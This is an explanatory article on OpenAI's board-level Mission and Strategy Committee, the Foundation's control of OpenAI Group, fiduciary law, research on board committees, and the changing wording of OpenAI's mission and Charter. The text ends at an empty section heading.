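# Mission and Strategy Committees on AI Company Boards: Purpose, Powers and Accountability

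## The OpenAI committee and the boards around it

A mission committee is a small group, usually of company directors, whose job is to keep an organisation to its stated purpose. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a Mission and Strategy Committee on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition it repeated in a letter to California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2025).

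Little public information exists about the committee, despite its broad subject. OpenAI described it in one clause of an announcement, and one sentence of an October 2025 legal agreement mentions it. Most of what else an outsider can learn comes from the two boards around the committee and the law that binds their directors.

### How the committee came about

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days under a mostly new board. In a message to staff on Altman's return, the new chair, Bret Taylor, promised to improve OpenAI's governance structure so that users, employees, partners and others could trust the organisation to keep thriving. The only committee he mentioned was one to oversee a review of the dismissal, and in December the board gave that review to the law firm WilmerHale.

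When the review ended on 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced its result and several changes to its board and governance. Three directors joined the board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman also returned to the board. The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The last change listed was the creation of additional board committees. OpenAI named one of them, a Mission & Strategy committee "focused on implementation and advancement of the core mission of OpenAI".

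That clause describes the committee's subject but gives it no powers, and leaves unclear whether the committee can approve or block anything or only advise. The description is also vague. "Implementation and advancement" could equally mean checking the company's plans against its purpose or helping management draw up those plans. If anything, the word "strategy" in the committee's name suggests planning.

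The committee next appeared nearly twenty months later, in an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who was in a position to object to OpenAI's planned restructuring. The two sides concluded the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California agreement) on 27 October 2025. OpenAI made a list of commitments, and the attorney general agreed, on conditions, to let the restructuring go ahead. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promised that members of the committee "will be available to meet with this Office semiannually". OpenAI had spoken of a single board in March 2024, but there have been two since October 2025, and paragraph 18 places the committee on the nonprofit's board.

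The parties wrote much less about the Mission and Strategy Committee than about other committees. Four consecutive paragraphs of the California agreement cover the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices and can halt a model's release, and they cite the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out its authority. OpenAI also promised that only independent directors would sit on the for-profit board's audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees. The agreement cites no resolution for the Mission and Strategy Committee and has no rule about who may join it.

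### Directors, charities and attorneys general

A board of directors has final legal responsibility for a corporation but rarely runs it day to day. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence in them. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the full board delegates part of its work. Some committees can decide matters in the board's name, while others can only make recommendations. Readers can usually tell which kind a committee is from its charter or the board resolution that created it, but not reliably from its name.

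Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the organisation's interests before their own. In an ordinary company, the duty of loyalty mainly benefits the shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe that duty to its purpose. Under the California agreement, which follows Delaware law on this point, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (the "NFP") owe their duties "to the NFP, the Mission, and the public beneficiaries of the NFP". This applies to every director of the nonprofit, whether or not they sit on the committee. Setting up the committee did not create these duties, and the board cannot use it to relieve the other directors of them.

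OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity in the American sense, a corporation that has no owners to receive its money and pays no income tax because it pursues a public purpose. OpenAI told the attorney general that its founders chose this form in 2015 because they believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. A well-known weakness of the form is that when directors neglect the charity's purpose, no shareholder can sue them or vote them out, and beneficiaries as numerous as all of humanity can hardly do so either.

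American states give that job to their attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. A California statute gives its attorney general "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts", and the office also oversees nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states have authority over it. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) identified California as the more likely source of pressure, because the state has an active charities bureau and may have more standing than Delaware to oversee OpenAI's daily operations.

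OpenAI's business, by contrast, does have shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's statute gives directors a lot of discretion in how they strike that balance. *Our structure*, OpenAI's public account of its organisation, makes a stronger claim, that the corporation "is required to advance its stated mission". This is right for safety and security decisions, because OpenAI agreed with California that the directors would consider only the mission in those decisions, and not the shareholders' financial interests. In all other decisions, the directors balance the two.

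### Two boards and one class of shares

OpenAI had run a for-profit subsidiary under its nonprofit since 2019. In a restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, presents the Foundation as the controlling body and the two as sharing one mission. OpenAI also committed to California that OpenAI Group's mission would be identical to the Foundation's. A Foundation committee on the mission therefore has good reason to consider what OpenAI Group does as well as the Foundation's grants.

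The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the California agreement omits the word "sole" when describing that power. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, described the right to remove directors as non-exclusive in an update soon after the deal closed. So someone besides the Foundation can apparently dismiss a director, though only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

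The Class N stock also gives the Foundation a veto over certain changes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B stock;
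- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

That list includes no product, budget or research plan. The veto protects the structure within which OpenAI Group operates. For decisions within that structure, the Foundation has to rely on the directors it appointed and, where safety is at stake, on the Safety and Security Committee. The structure is not permanent, because the Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N stock. But it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to an amendment that would materially reduce those shares' rights.

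A mission committee could be most useful on questions such as whether to approve a reworded mission or whether to surrender the Class N stock. Under the California agreement, all these powers belong to the Foundation or to its board as a whole, and the Mission and Strategy Committee has no written role in any of them.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group's equity, worth about $130 billion by OpenAI's figures. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47. The Class N stock lets the Foundation pick the entire board, which a shareholder with 26 per cent of an ordinary company could not expect to do. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive further shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

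When the board created the Mission and Strategy Committee, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a valuable business but had little money of its own to spend. The committee, if it still exists, now belongs to the country's largest charity by estimated assets, the OpenAI Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

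The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group boards have largely the same members. When OpenAI described the new structure, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was also to serve on the Group board. Taylor chairs both boards. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a possible stock market listing. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems with human interests from 2017 to 2021, had joined its board.

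### What is public about the committee, and what is missing

Web searches for the committee's name found no charter, list of members, or record of a meeting or decision. A search for the governance guidelines that the board adopted in March 2024 did not find their text either. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's site, names only the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation's home page, in a copy from 1 October 2026, covers the mission and three grant programmes but does not mention the Mission and Strategy Committee. Both omissions are weak evidence. OpenAI evidently does not keep *Our structure* current, since its list of directors leaves out everyone who joined in July and September 2026, and a home page would not usually describe board procedure.

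The nonprofit's tax return for 2024 covers the year in which the board announced the committee. Most American charities with at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets must file such a return, the Form 990, every year, and anyone may read it. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed in November 2025, the nonprofit reported nine voting directors, eight of them independent, and described the year's accomplishments. That description includes the Safety and Security Committee's chair, its 90 days of work and the five areas of its recommendations, but doesn't mention the Mission and Strategy Committee, which is more than two months older. Perhaps the older committee had done nothing that OpenAI thought worth reporting, or perhaps OpenAI did not consider a strategy committee an accomplishment. Part VI of the form, on governance, would be a better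 place to look for evidence of the committee's role. It includes a question on whether the organisation documents the meetings of each committee that has authority to act for the board, and Schedule O has room for longer explanations.

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a digest of the nonprofit's tax returns, lists the directors' pay for each year but not their committee roles. OpenAI announced Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo as directors on the same day, yet for 2024 Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 from organisations related to the nonprofit, while the other two received $127,500 each. A fee for chairing a committee could explain the difference, but so could several other things, and nothing connects it to this committee.

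A board committee normally takes its members from the board, so the pool of possible members was small. Judging by the names in a companion announcement from OpenAI, the board had seven directors in March 2024: Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo. Summers and Simo are no longer among the directors in *Our structure*, so even a full list of the committee's first members, if one came to light, would not establish who sits on it now.

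People with a strong interest in the matter have not found more. Not For Private Gain (2026), whose contributors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode AI, reviewed each of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It rated the commitment to regular meetings with the attorneys general "presumed compliant" and added that nothing about the timing or content of those meetings was public. It also cites testimony from the 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's suit against the company and its chief executive. The cited testimony covers the Safety and Security Committee and the Foundation's staff but not the Mission and Strategy Committee.

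The exhibits from that trial could still contain minutes or committee papers. A prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public, could also contain relevant information. But a prospectus for OpenAI Group would describe OpenAI Group's own committees first, and might mention a Foundation committee only where it explained who controls the company.

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, naming four directors on it and giving it a task and a 90-day deadline. Such openness looks like the exception. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees OpenAI had promised for OpenAI Group's board exist, or of who sits on them. OpenAI's silence about the Mission and Strategy Committee fits this general habit, so it doesn't show that the committee is idle or that OpenAI has something particular to hide about it.

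It is uncertain whether the committee still exists. The latest evidence is paragraph 18, from 27 October 2025. The committee very probably existed then, because a company does not normally promise a state's chief legal officer regular meetings with a body it is about to wind up. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had announced no changes to the nonprofit's governance since the restructuring. This is only weak support for thinking that the committee continues, because OpenAI has published so little about it that the company could dissolve it or let it lapse without the public noticing.

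## Why a board would give its mission to a committee

Every director of the OpenAI Foundation already owes a duty to its mission, so a committee has to add something else. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family's charitable foundation, Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". But the court declined to second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face. Fred Kirby had acted for eleven years as the foundation's only member, although its certificate required at least three, and had then secretly appointed his wife and children. The court left him in place because nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he made any.

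The duty is broad, but a charity's directors can neglect its purpose for a long time before a court steps in. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, points out that the law also lets many charity boards set the goals by which they are judged, so accountability to the mission can look empty. If the mission is to get regular attention, the board has to arrange it, and a committee is one way to do that.

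### What a committee could add

The simplest reason is time, because a full board meets a limited number of times a year and deals with urgent matters first. The mission has no deadline, so it is seldom urgent and tends to be neglected unless somebody has the job of raising it. A committee has its own meetings and agenda. In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) found that committees formally made up of outside directors accounted for 25 per cent of all director meetings at the American companies they studied in 1996, and 45 per cent in 2010. They also counted 2.3 committee meetings for every full board meeting.

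OpenAI's directors have a lot of other work that could crowd out the mission. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a Foundation that planned to invest at least $1 billion that year while hiring the heads of its programmes and searching for an executive director. Most of the same people also direct OpenAI Group, which Dina reported in July was considering a stock market debut in 2027. The case for a committee is weak where it assumes that a committee creates time. Its members are the same busy directors, so it helps only if they put in extra hours or give something else up.

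A board might also want expertise. This argument assumes that judging the mission takes knowledge most directors lack, that the board can find people who have it, and that it will put them on the committee. The last assumption often fails. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee*, Chu, Li and Zou (2025) found that members of such committees had about as much relevant expertise as their full boards. OpenAI's clearest example of a specialist appointment concerns a different body, the Safety and Security Committee, where Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he hoped to "provide expertise and assistance". It is harder to say who the experts on benefiting all of humanity would be. An economist would know part of it and an AI researcher another part, but neither could settle how to weigh the parts.

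A third reason is that a committee can form its own view, apart from management's. Executives write most of what a board reads, and they have a stake in their own plans. Directors who meet without them can ask for other information and disagree without the chief executive present. Chu and colleagues add that small groups may be less prone to groupthink than a full board. All of this depends on keeping executives off the committee, or at least in a minority. Companies do not reliably do that. In the same data, members of social-responsibility committees were more likely than other directors to be company insiders. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and no published rule keeps him off the Mission and Strategy Committee.

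Finally, a regulator needs a contact at the company, and a standing committee provides a few directors who follow the subject from year to year. Senior managers can explain the company's operations, but they speak for management, and a whole board is too large for a working conversation. This is the only one of the four reasons OpenAI has put in writing. It promised that committee members will meet California's attorney general. But a single named director could also do this, so the promise better explains why OpenAI needs a contact than why it needs a committee.

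### The ice cream case

The best-known legal argument for board-level monitoring comes from a case involving Blue Bell Creameries, one of America's largest ice cream makers. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to the company killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder then sued its executives and directors, alleging that inspectors had found problems at the plants from 2009 onwards and that managers had received ten positive listeria tests during 2014. The only mention of sanitation in the board's minutes for that year is a note that an outside audit "went well".

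The trial court dismissed the suit. Because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and managers who reported regularly to the board on operations, the court thought the shareholder was complaining only that the monitoring had worked badly. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) reversed the decision for the Delaware Supreme Court.

Strine applied the Caremark rule, named after a 1996 case. Directors breach their duty of loyalty by acting in bad faith if they make no effort to set up a system that would report problems to them, or if they have one and consciously fail to oversee it. Blue Bell's manuals and audits did not help the directors, because those showed what managers were doing, not what the board had arranged to hear. The complaint described a board with no food-safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule that managers must report on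 it. Strine wrote that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold, in effect, one product.

The court in *Marchand* used "mission critical" to mean central to the business. Blue Bell had no charitable purpose, and the ruling does not require any board to set up a committee for its mission. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to food safety is the safety of its models, which the Safety and Security Committee covers. *Marchand* therefore supports a mission committee only by analogy. It shows that directors who rely on managers for news may hear about a favourable audit but not about bad test results, which is one reason to want a view independent of management. Another is that personal ties can compromise a director's judgment. The court doubted that Blue Bell's retired finance chief could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, because the chief executive's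 family had made the finance chief's career. It had this doubt even though he had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question.

The court decided only that the case could go forward, drawing all fair inferences from the complaint in the shareholder's favour. It did not find that the directors had done anything wrong. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the ruling was not a "sea change" in directors' duties. The test is also undemanding, since a court asks whether the board tried in good faith to set up a system, not whether the system worked. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when a board can point to a relevant committee, a reporting protocol or outside monitors. That gives directors a reason of their own to set up a committee, though one that does fairly little might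 protect them nearly as well as an active one.

### Someone else's job

A committee can weaken a board's oversight of its mission. Directors who know that four colleagues look after the mission may stop doing so themselves, and may not learn enough to notice when those colleagues make mistakes. Chu and colleagues call this information segregation, and note that directors outside the committee might also conceal or manipulate information to gain influence.

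Adams and her co-authors reported in a 2015 abstract of *Death by Committee?* that giving formal authority to committees made up entirely of outsiders can impair communication and decision-making. In a 2016 draft, Adams and colleagues found that average Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, fell by 4.1 per cent after American governance reforms of the early 2000s led boards to delegate more. This is better evidence of cause than most, because the reforms pushed boards to delegate and companies were not simply choosing committees that suited them. Still, much else changed in those years, and a lower market value does not show that a company served its purpose less well.

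The usual reply is that a board can delegate work to a committee but keeps its duty. UNSW BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?* describes the ordinary arrangement, in which committees recommend and the full board remains collectively responsible for the decision. Chu and colleagues also give an argument that delegation can strengthen responsibility. When everyone is responsible for a subject, each director can leave it to the others, but naming a few directors makes it harder for them to avoid it.

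Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the committee reports back to the board. The trouble that Adams and colleagues found came with formal authority, so a committee that advises the full board and brings its disagreements there should avoid much of it. But a board can more easily ignore a committee that only advises.

### Committees for show

A board may also create a committee mainly so that the company can announce it. Organisation theorists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a structure that outsiders expect but carries on as before. It is reasonable to suspect this of OpenAI, which announced its committee when it badly needed to restore trust in its governance. But the timing doesn't prove it, because a board that had just learned from a bad experience would do the same.

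Mission committees are too rare, and their goals too hard to measure, for much statistical study. Researchers have had more success studying the board committees that oversee a company's environmental and social conduct, because outsiders can count tonnes of carbon and injured workers. The largest study, by Chu and colleagues, covered 18,643 listed companies in 71 countries from 2002 to 2018. They searched a database of directors for committees with relevant names and found 704 different names. They then compared each company's results with and without a committee, allowing for changes common to all companies in a given year.

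Companies with a committee had no statistically significant change in carbon emissions in the first two years, but their emissions were 8.8 per cent lower in the third. Employee injuries fell sooner, by 5 to 8 per cent a year over the three years. The companies also adopted more policies, staff training and pay targets linked to sustainability, which suggests how a committee might have produced these results.

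The committees may not have caused these changes. Comparing a company with itself over time accounts for whatever is permanent about it, such as its industry or a long-standing culture, but not for a change in its leaders' priorities. If new leaders decide to clean up a company, they may set up a committee and cut emissions in the same year, making it look as if the committee caused the cuts. Chu and colleagues therefore also matched up to 1,376 companies that set up a committee with similar ones in the same country and industry that never did, and the results held. They still say that they cannot show cause, because the committee may be one part of a wider plan to become more sustainable.

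That worry is more serious because the researchers found no significant improvement in emissions or injuries in India and South Africa, which made such committees compulsory for many companies. That would be expected if improvement depends on a company's willingness to change and the committee merely accompanies it. The researchers acknowledge that other features of the two countries could explain the result. If it holds more widely, it is discouraging for compulsory mission committees, such as those French law requires of some companies.

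Orazalin (2023), in *Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance*, found less favourable results. Overall, companies with a board sustainability committee had a higher market value but did not seem to do better on carbon, although the relationships the study tested varied between groups of countries, sectors and periods. Orazalin takes the overall evidence to support the view that companies use climate initiatives symbolically. The findings held up under statistical checks for reverse causation and for bias in which companies entered the sample. These checks reduce, but don't remove, the possibility that the results reflect the kind of company that sets up a committee. Timing may partly explain the disagreement with Chu and colleagues, who also saw no clear change in emissions until the third year.

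On balance, the studies suggest that these committees are not always for show. They do not show that a committee would improve a company whose leaders did not want to change. Chu and colleagues also found that companies later dissolved about one in six of the committees, often after dealing with the concerns that led to them. OpenAI could likewise have dissolved a committee it created at the end of a governance crisis.

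### Mission and strategy in one committee

The name of OpenAI's committee, "Mission and Strategy", is ambiguous. It could mean that the mission limits the strategy, so the committee's job is to reject plans that do not fit. It could also mean that the committee explains how the strategy, whatever it is, advances the mission. Other boards keep the two subjects separate. The French reinsurer SCOR, for example, already had a strategic committee when it created another for social responsibility in 2017, as Chu and colleagues describe.

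Some evidence suggests that a narrow remit helps. Pirazzi Maffiola and Cambrea (2026), in *Sustainability-Focused or Unfocused CSR Committees*, studied all the industrial companies listed on the Milan exchange and found better environmental performance only where the committee's mandate focused on sustainability. This association may not be causal, because a company that cares about sustainability is also more likely to write a focused mandate. The best defence of a joint committee is that a company advances or damages its mission mostly through its large strategic choices, and a committee that never saw them would have little to judge.

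A decision about advertising is a useful test because it affects both money and the mission. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in American adults on its Free and Go tiers (OpenAI, 2026). Its more expensive subscriptions remained ad-free.

If the mission limits the strategy, the committee would ask before the launch how advertising might leave users worse off, and it could say no. Some of OpenAI's rules look as if they came from such questions. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. Its *Ad policies* treat grief, serious illness and financial hardship as areas of personal vulnerability that call for limits. But a company that cared only about revenue might adopt much the same rules, because users who stop trusting ChatGPT will leave. OpenAI also says that the permitted categories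 of advertising "may expand over time".

Now suppose the committee starts from the strategy. It would reason that the mission calls for wide access, that free access costs money and that advertising raises that money. OpenAI's public case for advertising follows this reasoning. The first of its advertising principles, "Mission alignment", is that "our pursuit of advertising is always in support of that mission". In January its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a panel at Davos that the company needed a strong business model because AGI was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Before it introduced advertising, OpenAI had already presented free access to its products as delivery of the mission in its 2025 letter to California's attorney general.

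Each step of that argument is plausible, but it would justify almost any profitable product, since profits can always pay for free access. It also leaves out critics' main question. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. A committee that limited strategy would have to answer that question before the launch, and would probably compare advertising with other ways to pay for free access, such as higher prices for businesses.

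OpenAI's public statements fit the second reading better, although companies usually defend a decision in public more confidently than they debated it in private. No public information links the Mission and Strategy Committee to the decision. The committee's view would have mattered because the board could probably consider shareholders' profits when deciding whether to fund ChatGPT through advertising. The mission-only rule for safety and security might cover an advertisement aimed at someone in distress, but it probably doesn't cover that funding decision.

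## What the mission requires

A committee that checks OpenAI's plans against its mission must first know which statement of the mission to use. OpenAI has worded the mission differently in its certificate of incorporation, tax filings and Charter, and on its website, and these versions differ in legal force.

### Certificate, tax filings and website

The certificate of incorporation, which founders file with the state to create a corporation, carries the most weight. A charity's directors must serve the purpose stated in its certificate. A copy of OpenAI's first certificate, from December 2015, is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It gives the purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Under the certificate, OpenAI would seek to release technology as open source "when applicable", and the corporation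 was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate did not mention AGI or humanity.

OpenAI has since rewritten the clause. The current purpose, as quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the words about private gain remain. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the mission includes the extra phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". That phrase may come from the attorney general's staff or from the certificate, which would make safety part of OpenAI's legal purpose.

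A charity also describes its mission on its annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI's goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. For 2018 it dropped a promise to share its plans openly. For 2021 it wrote that it would build and deploy safe AI itself. For 2022 it added the word "safely", making the mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it kept that wording for 2023. For 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

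Press coverage focused on the word "safely". Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing contained it, but of the texts she reproduces, only those for 2022 and 2023 do. All the earlier filings referred to "safe" AI technology, though, so OpenAI did remove every mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued in The Conversation that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

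The deletion looks less dramatic because the short sentence was already in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI (2019) also used it on its website, adding "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". So OpenAI was bringing its tax return into line with wording it had used for years. A tax return also cannot amend a certificate, although Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. The deletion probably removed no legal duty, but it ended a yearly public statement that OpenAI understood its mission to include safety.

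OpenAI also deleted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and this deletion may matter more than the other. The certificate's words on private gain do not replace the deleted phrase, because a charity can come under heavy pressure to earn money even if nobody intends to get rich.

OpenAI also sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". A company with that mission cannot fulfil it by letting somebody else build AGI, as it could if its mission were to ensure that AGI is beneficial. The open letter counters the lawyers' wording with a quote from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." A committee that used the lawyers' wording would find it hard to ever recommend that OpenAI stop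 building AGI.

In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". "As of" is most naturally read as fixing the mission on the day of the restructuring and leaving later amendments open. Delaware's summary, in which the mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", is a little stronger. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in OpenAI Group's mission. This requirement does not cover the Foundation's own mission, but the two missions must be identical, so the Foundation could hardly change one without the other. The agreement refers only to the certificate, so OpenAI did not breach it by shortening the mission on its tax return a few weeks later. Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission between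 the restructuring and September 2026.

### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI's more detailed promises are in its Charter, which OpenAI still publishes on its website. It has four headings.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Because it expects to need a lot of money, it promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

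Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to promote the adoption of that research by other developers. The same section includes the Charter's most unusual promise, known as stop-and-assist. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

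"Technical leadership" is closer to a theory than a promise: OpenAI believed that advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's impact on society, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI. This is in tension with stop-and-assist, since a company that must stay at the cutting edge always has a reason to keep racing. But the Charter presents leadership as a means to be effective, so the specific promise to stop should prevail when the two conflict.

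Finally, under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI commits to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI could therefore keep its model-building methods secret without breaching the Charter, though withholding safety findings might breach it.

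The Charter's legal force is uncertain. According to the open letter, investors and employees of the for-profit created in 2019 signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. After the restructuring, Not For Private Gain counted the Charter, including stop-and-assist, among the safeguards that had survived. Delaware secured a commitment that OpenAI Group would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In the California agreement, OpenAI Group promises only to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use. Changes to the Charter are not on California's list of actions that need the Foundation's approval, or on its list of those that need 21 days' notice. OpenAI Group may therefore be able to rewrite the Charter alone, though both attorneys general could object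 that they had relied on the text.

### The principles of 2026

In April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI's work:

- **Democratization:** OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone.
- **Empowerment:** users should have wide freedom, with more caution where the risks are uncertain.
- **Universal prosperity:** everyone should have access to cheap and capable AI, which may require new economic models and a great deal of infrastructure.
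- **Resilience:** OpenAI will work with governments and other companies on dangers that no lab can handle alone, such as new pathogens.
- **Adaptability:** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns.

Altman's principles add material on democratic decisions and the freedom of users, which the Charter doesn't mention, and on preparing society for dangerous models, which it covers only briefly. But they omit the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity, its promise on conflicts of interest, and its stop-and-assist commitment. The closest Altman came to stop-and-assist was to write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That suggests a joint pause, in which OpenAI would not have to give way to a rival.

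Euronews (2026) contrasted the Charter's explicit commitment to building AGI safely with the newer emphasis on society adapting to each level of capability. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Altman wrote that OpenAI still has to make safe systems. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* criticizes the principles for also serving as a rationale for OpenAI's business moves. Altman's text supports this criticism, because he attributes OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute", while its revenue is relatively small, to its belief in universal prosperity.

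Altman did not mention or repeal the Charter in his post, but managers will probably work from the newer text. He promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI has not announced that it has given up stop-and-assist, so either that commitment still stands or OpenAI has broken its promise of transparency. A mission committee could ask management whether the commitment still stands.

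### Outcomes, rules and motives

Some of these clauses set an outcome for OpenAI to achieve, some set rules for its conduct, and others limit the motives on which it may act. A committee would need different evidence for each type.

OpenAI would breach its duty to pursue the outcome if it gave up trying, or followed a plan that its directors had no honest reason to think would help. A bad outcome alone would not show a breach, because a rival could build an AGI that harms people even if OpenAI acted well throughout. A rule of conduct applies to what the company does, so the company can breach it even if no harm follows. A limit on motives is the hardest to check, because a decision that was right on its merits can still breach it if the directors made it for a forbidden reason. Evidence of their reasons would be in minutes, board papers and emails.

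| Clause | Kind | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AGI benefits all of humanity (certificate) | Outcome | Abandoning the aim, or adopting a plan with no honest link to it |
| No organisation for private gain (certificate) | Motive | Approving a deal mainly to enrich insiders or investors |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions (California agreement) | Motive | Releasing a risky model early to please shareholders |
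| Avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power (Charter) | Rule | Knowingly supplying a system for such a use |
| Minimise conflicts of interest (Charter) | Rule that protects motives | Letting a director with a stake in a deal vote on it |
| Do safety research and promote its adoption (Charter) | Rule | Ending the research, or withholding findings without a safety reason |
| Stop and assist (Charter) | Rule | Continuing to compete once the conditions are met |
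| Stay at the cutting edge (Charter) | Means to the outcome | None from falling behind alone |
| Cooperate and provide public goods (Charter) | Rule, loosely worded | Refusing all joint work and sharing no safety research |
| Be open about changed principles (2026) | Rule | Dropping a principle without announcing it |

Most of the 2026 principles describe outcomes or beliefs, so they would be hard to breach. The promise to be open about changes is the main exception.

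### Three hard cases

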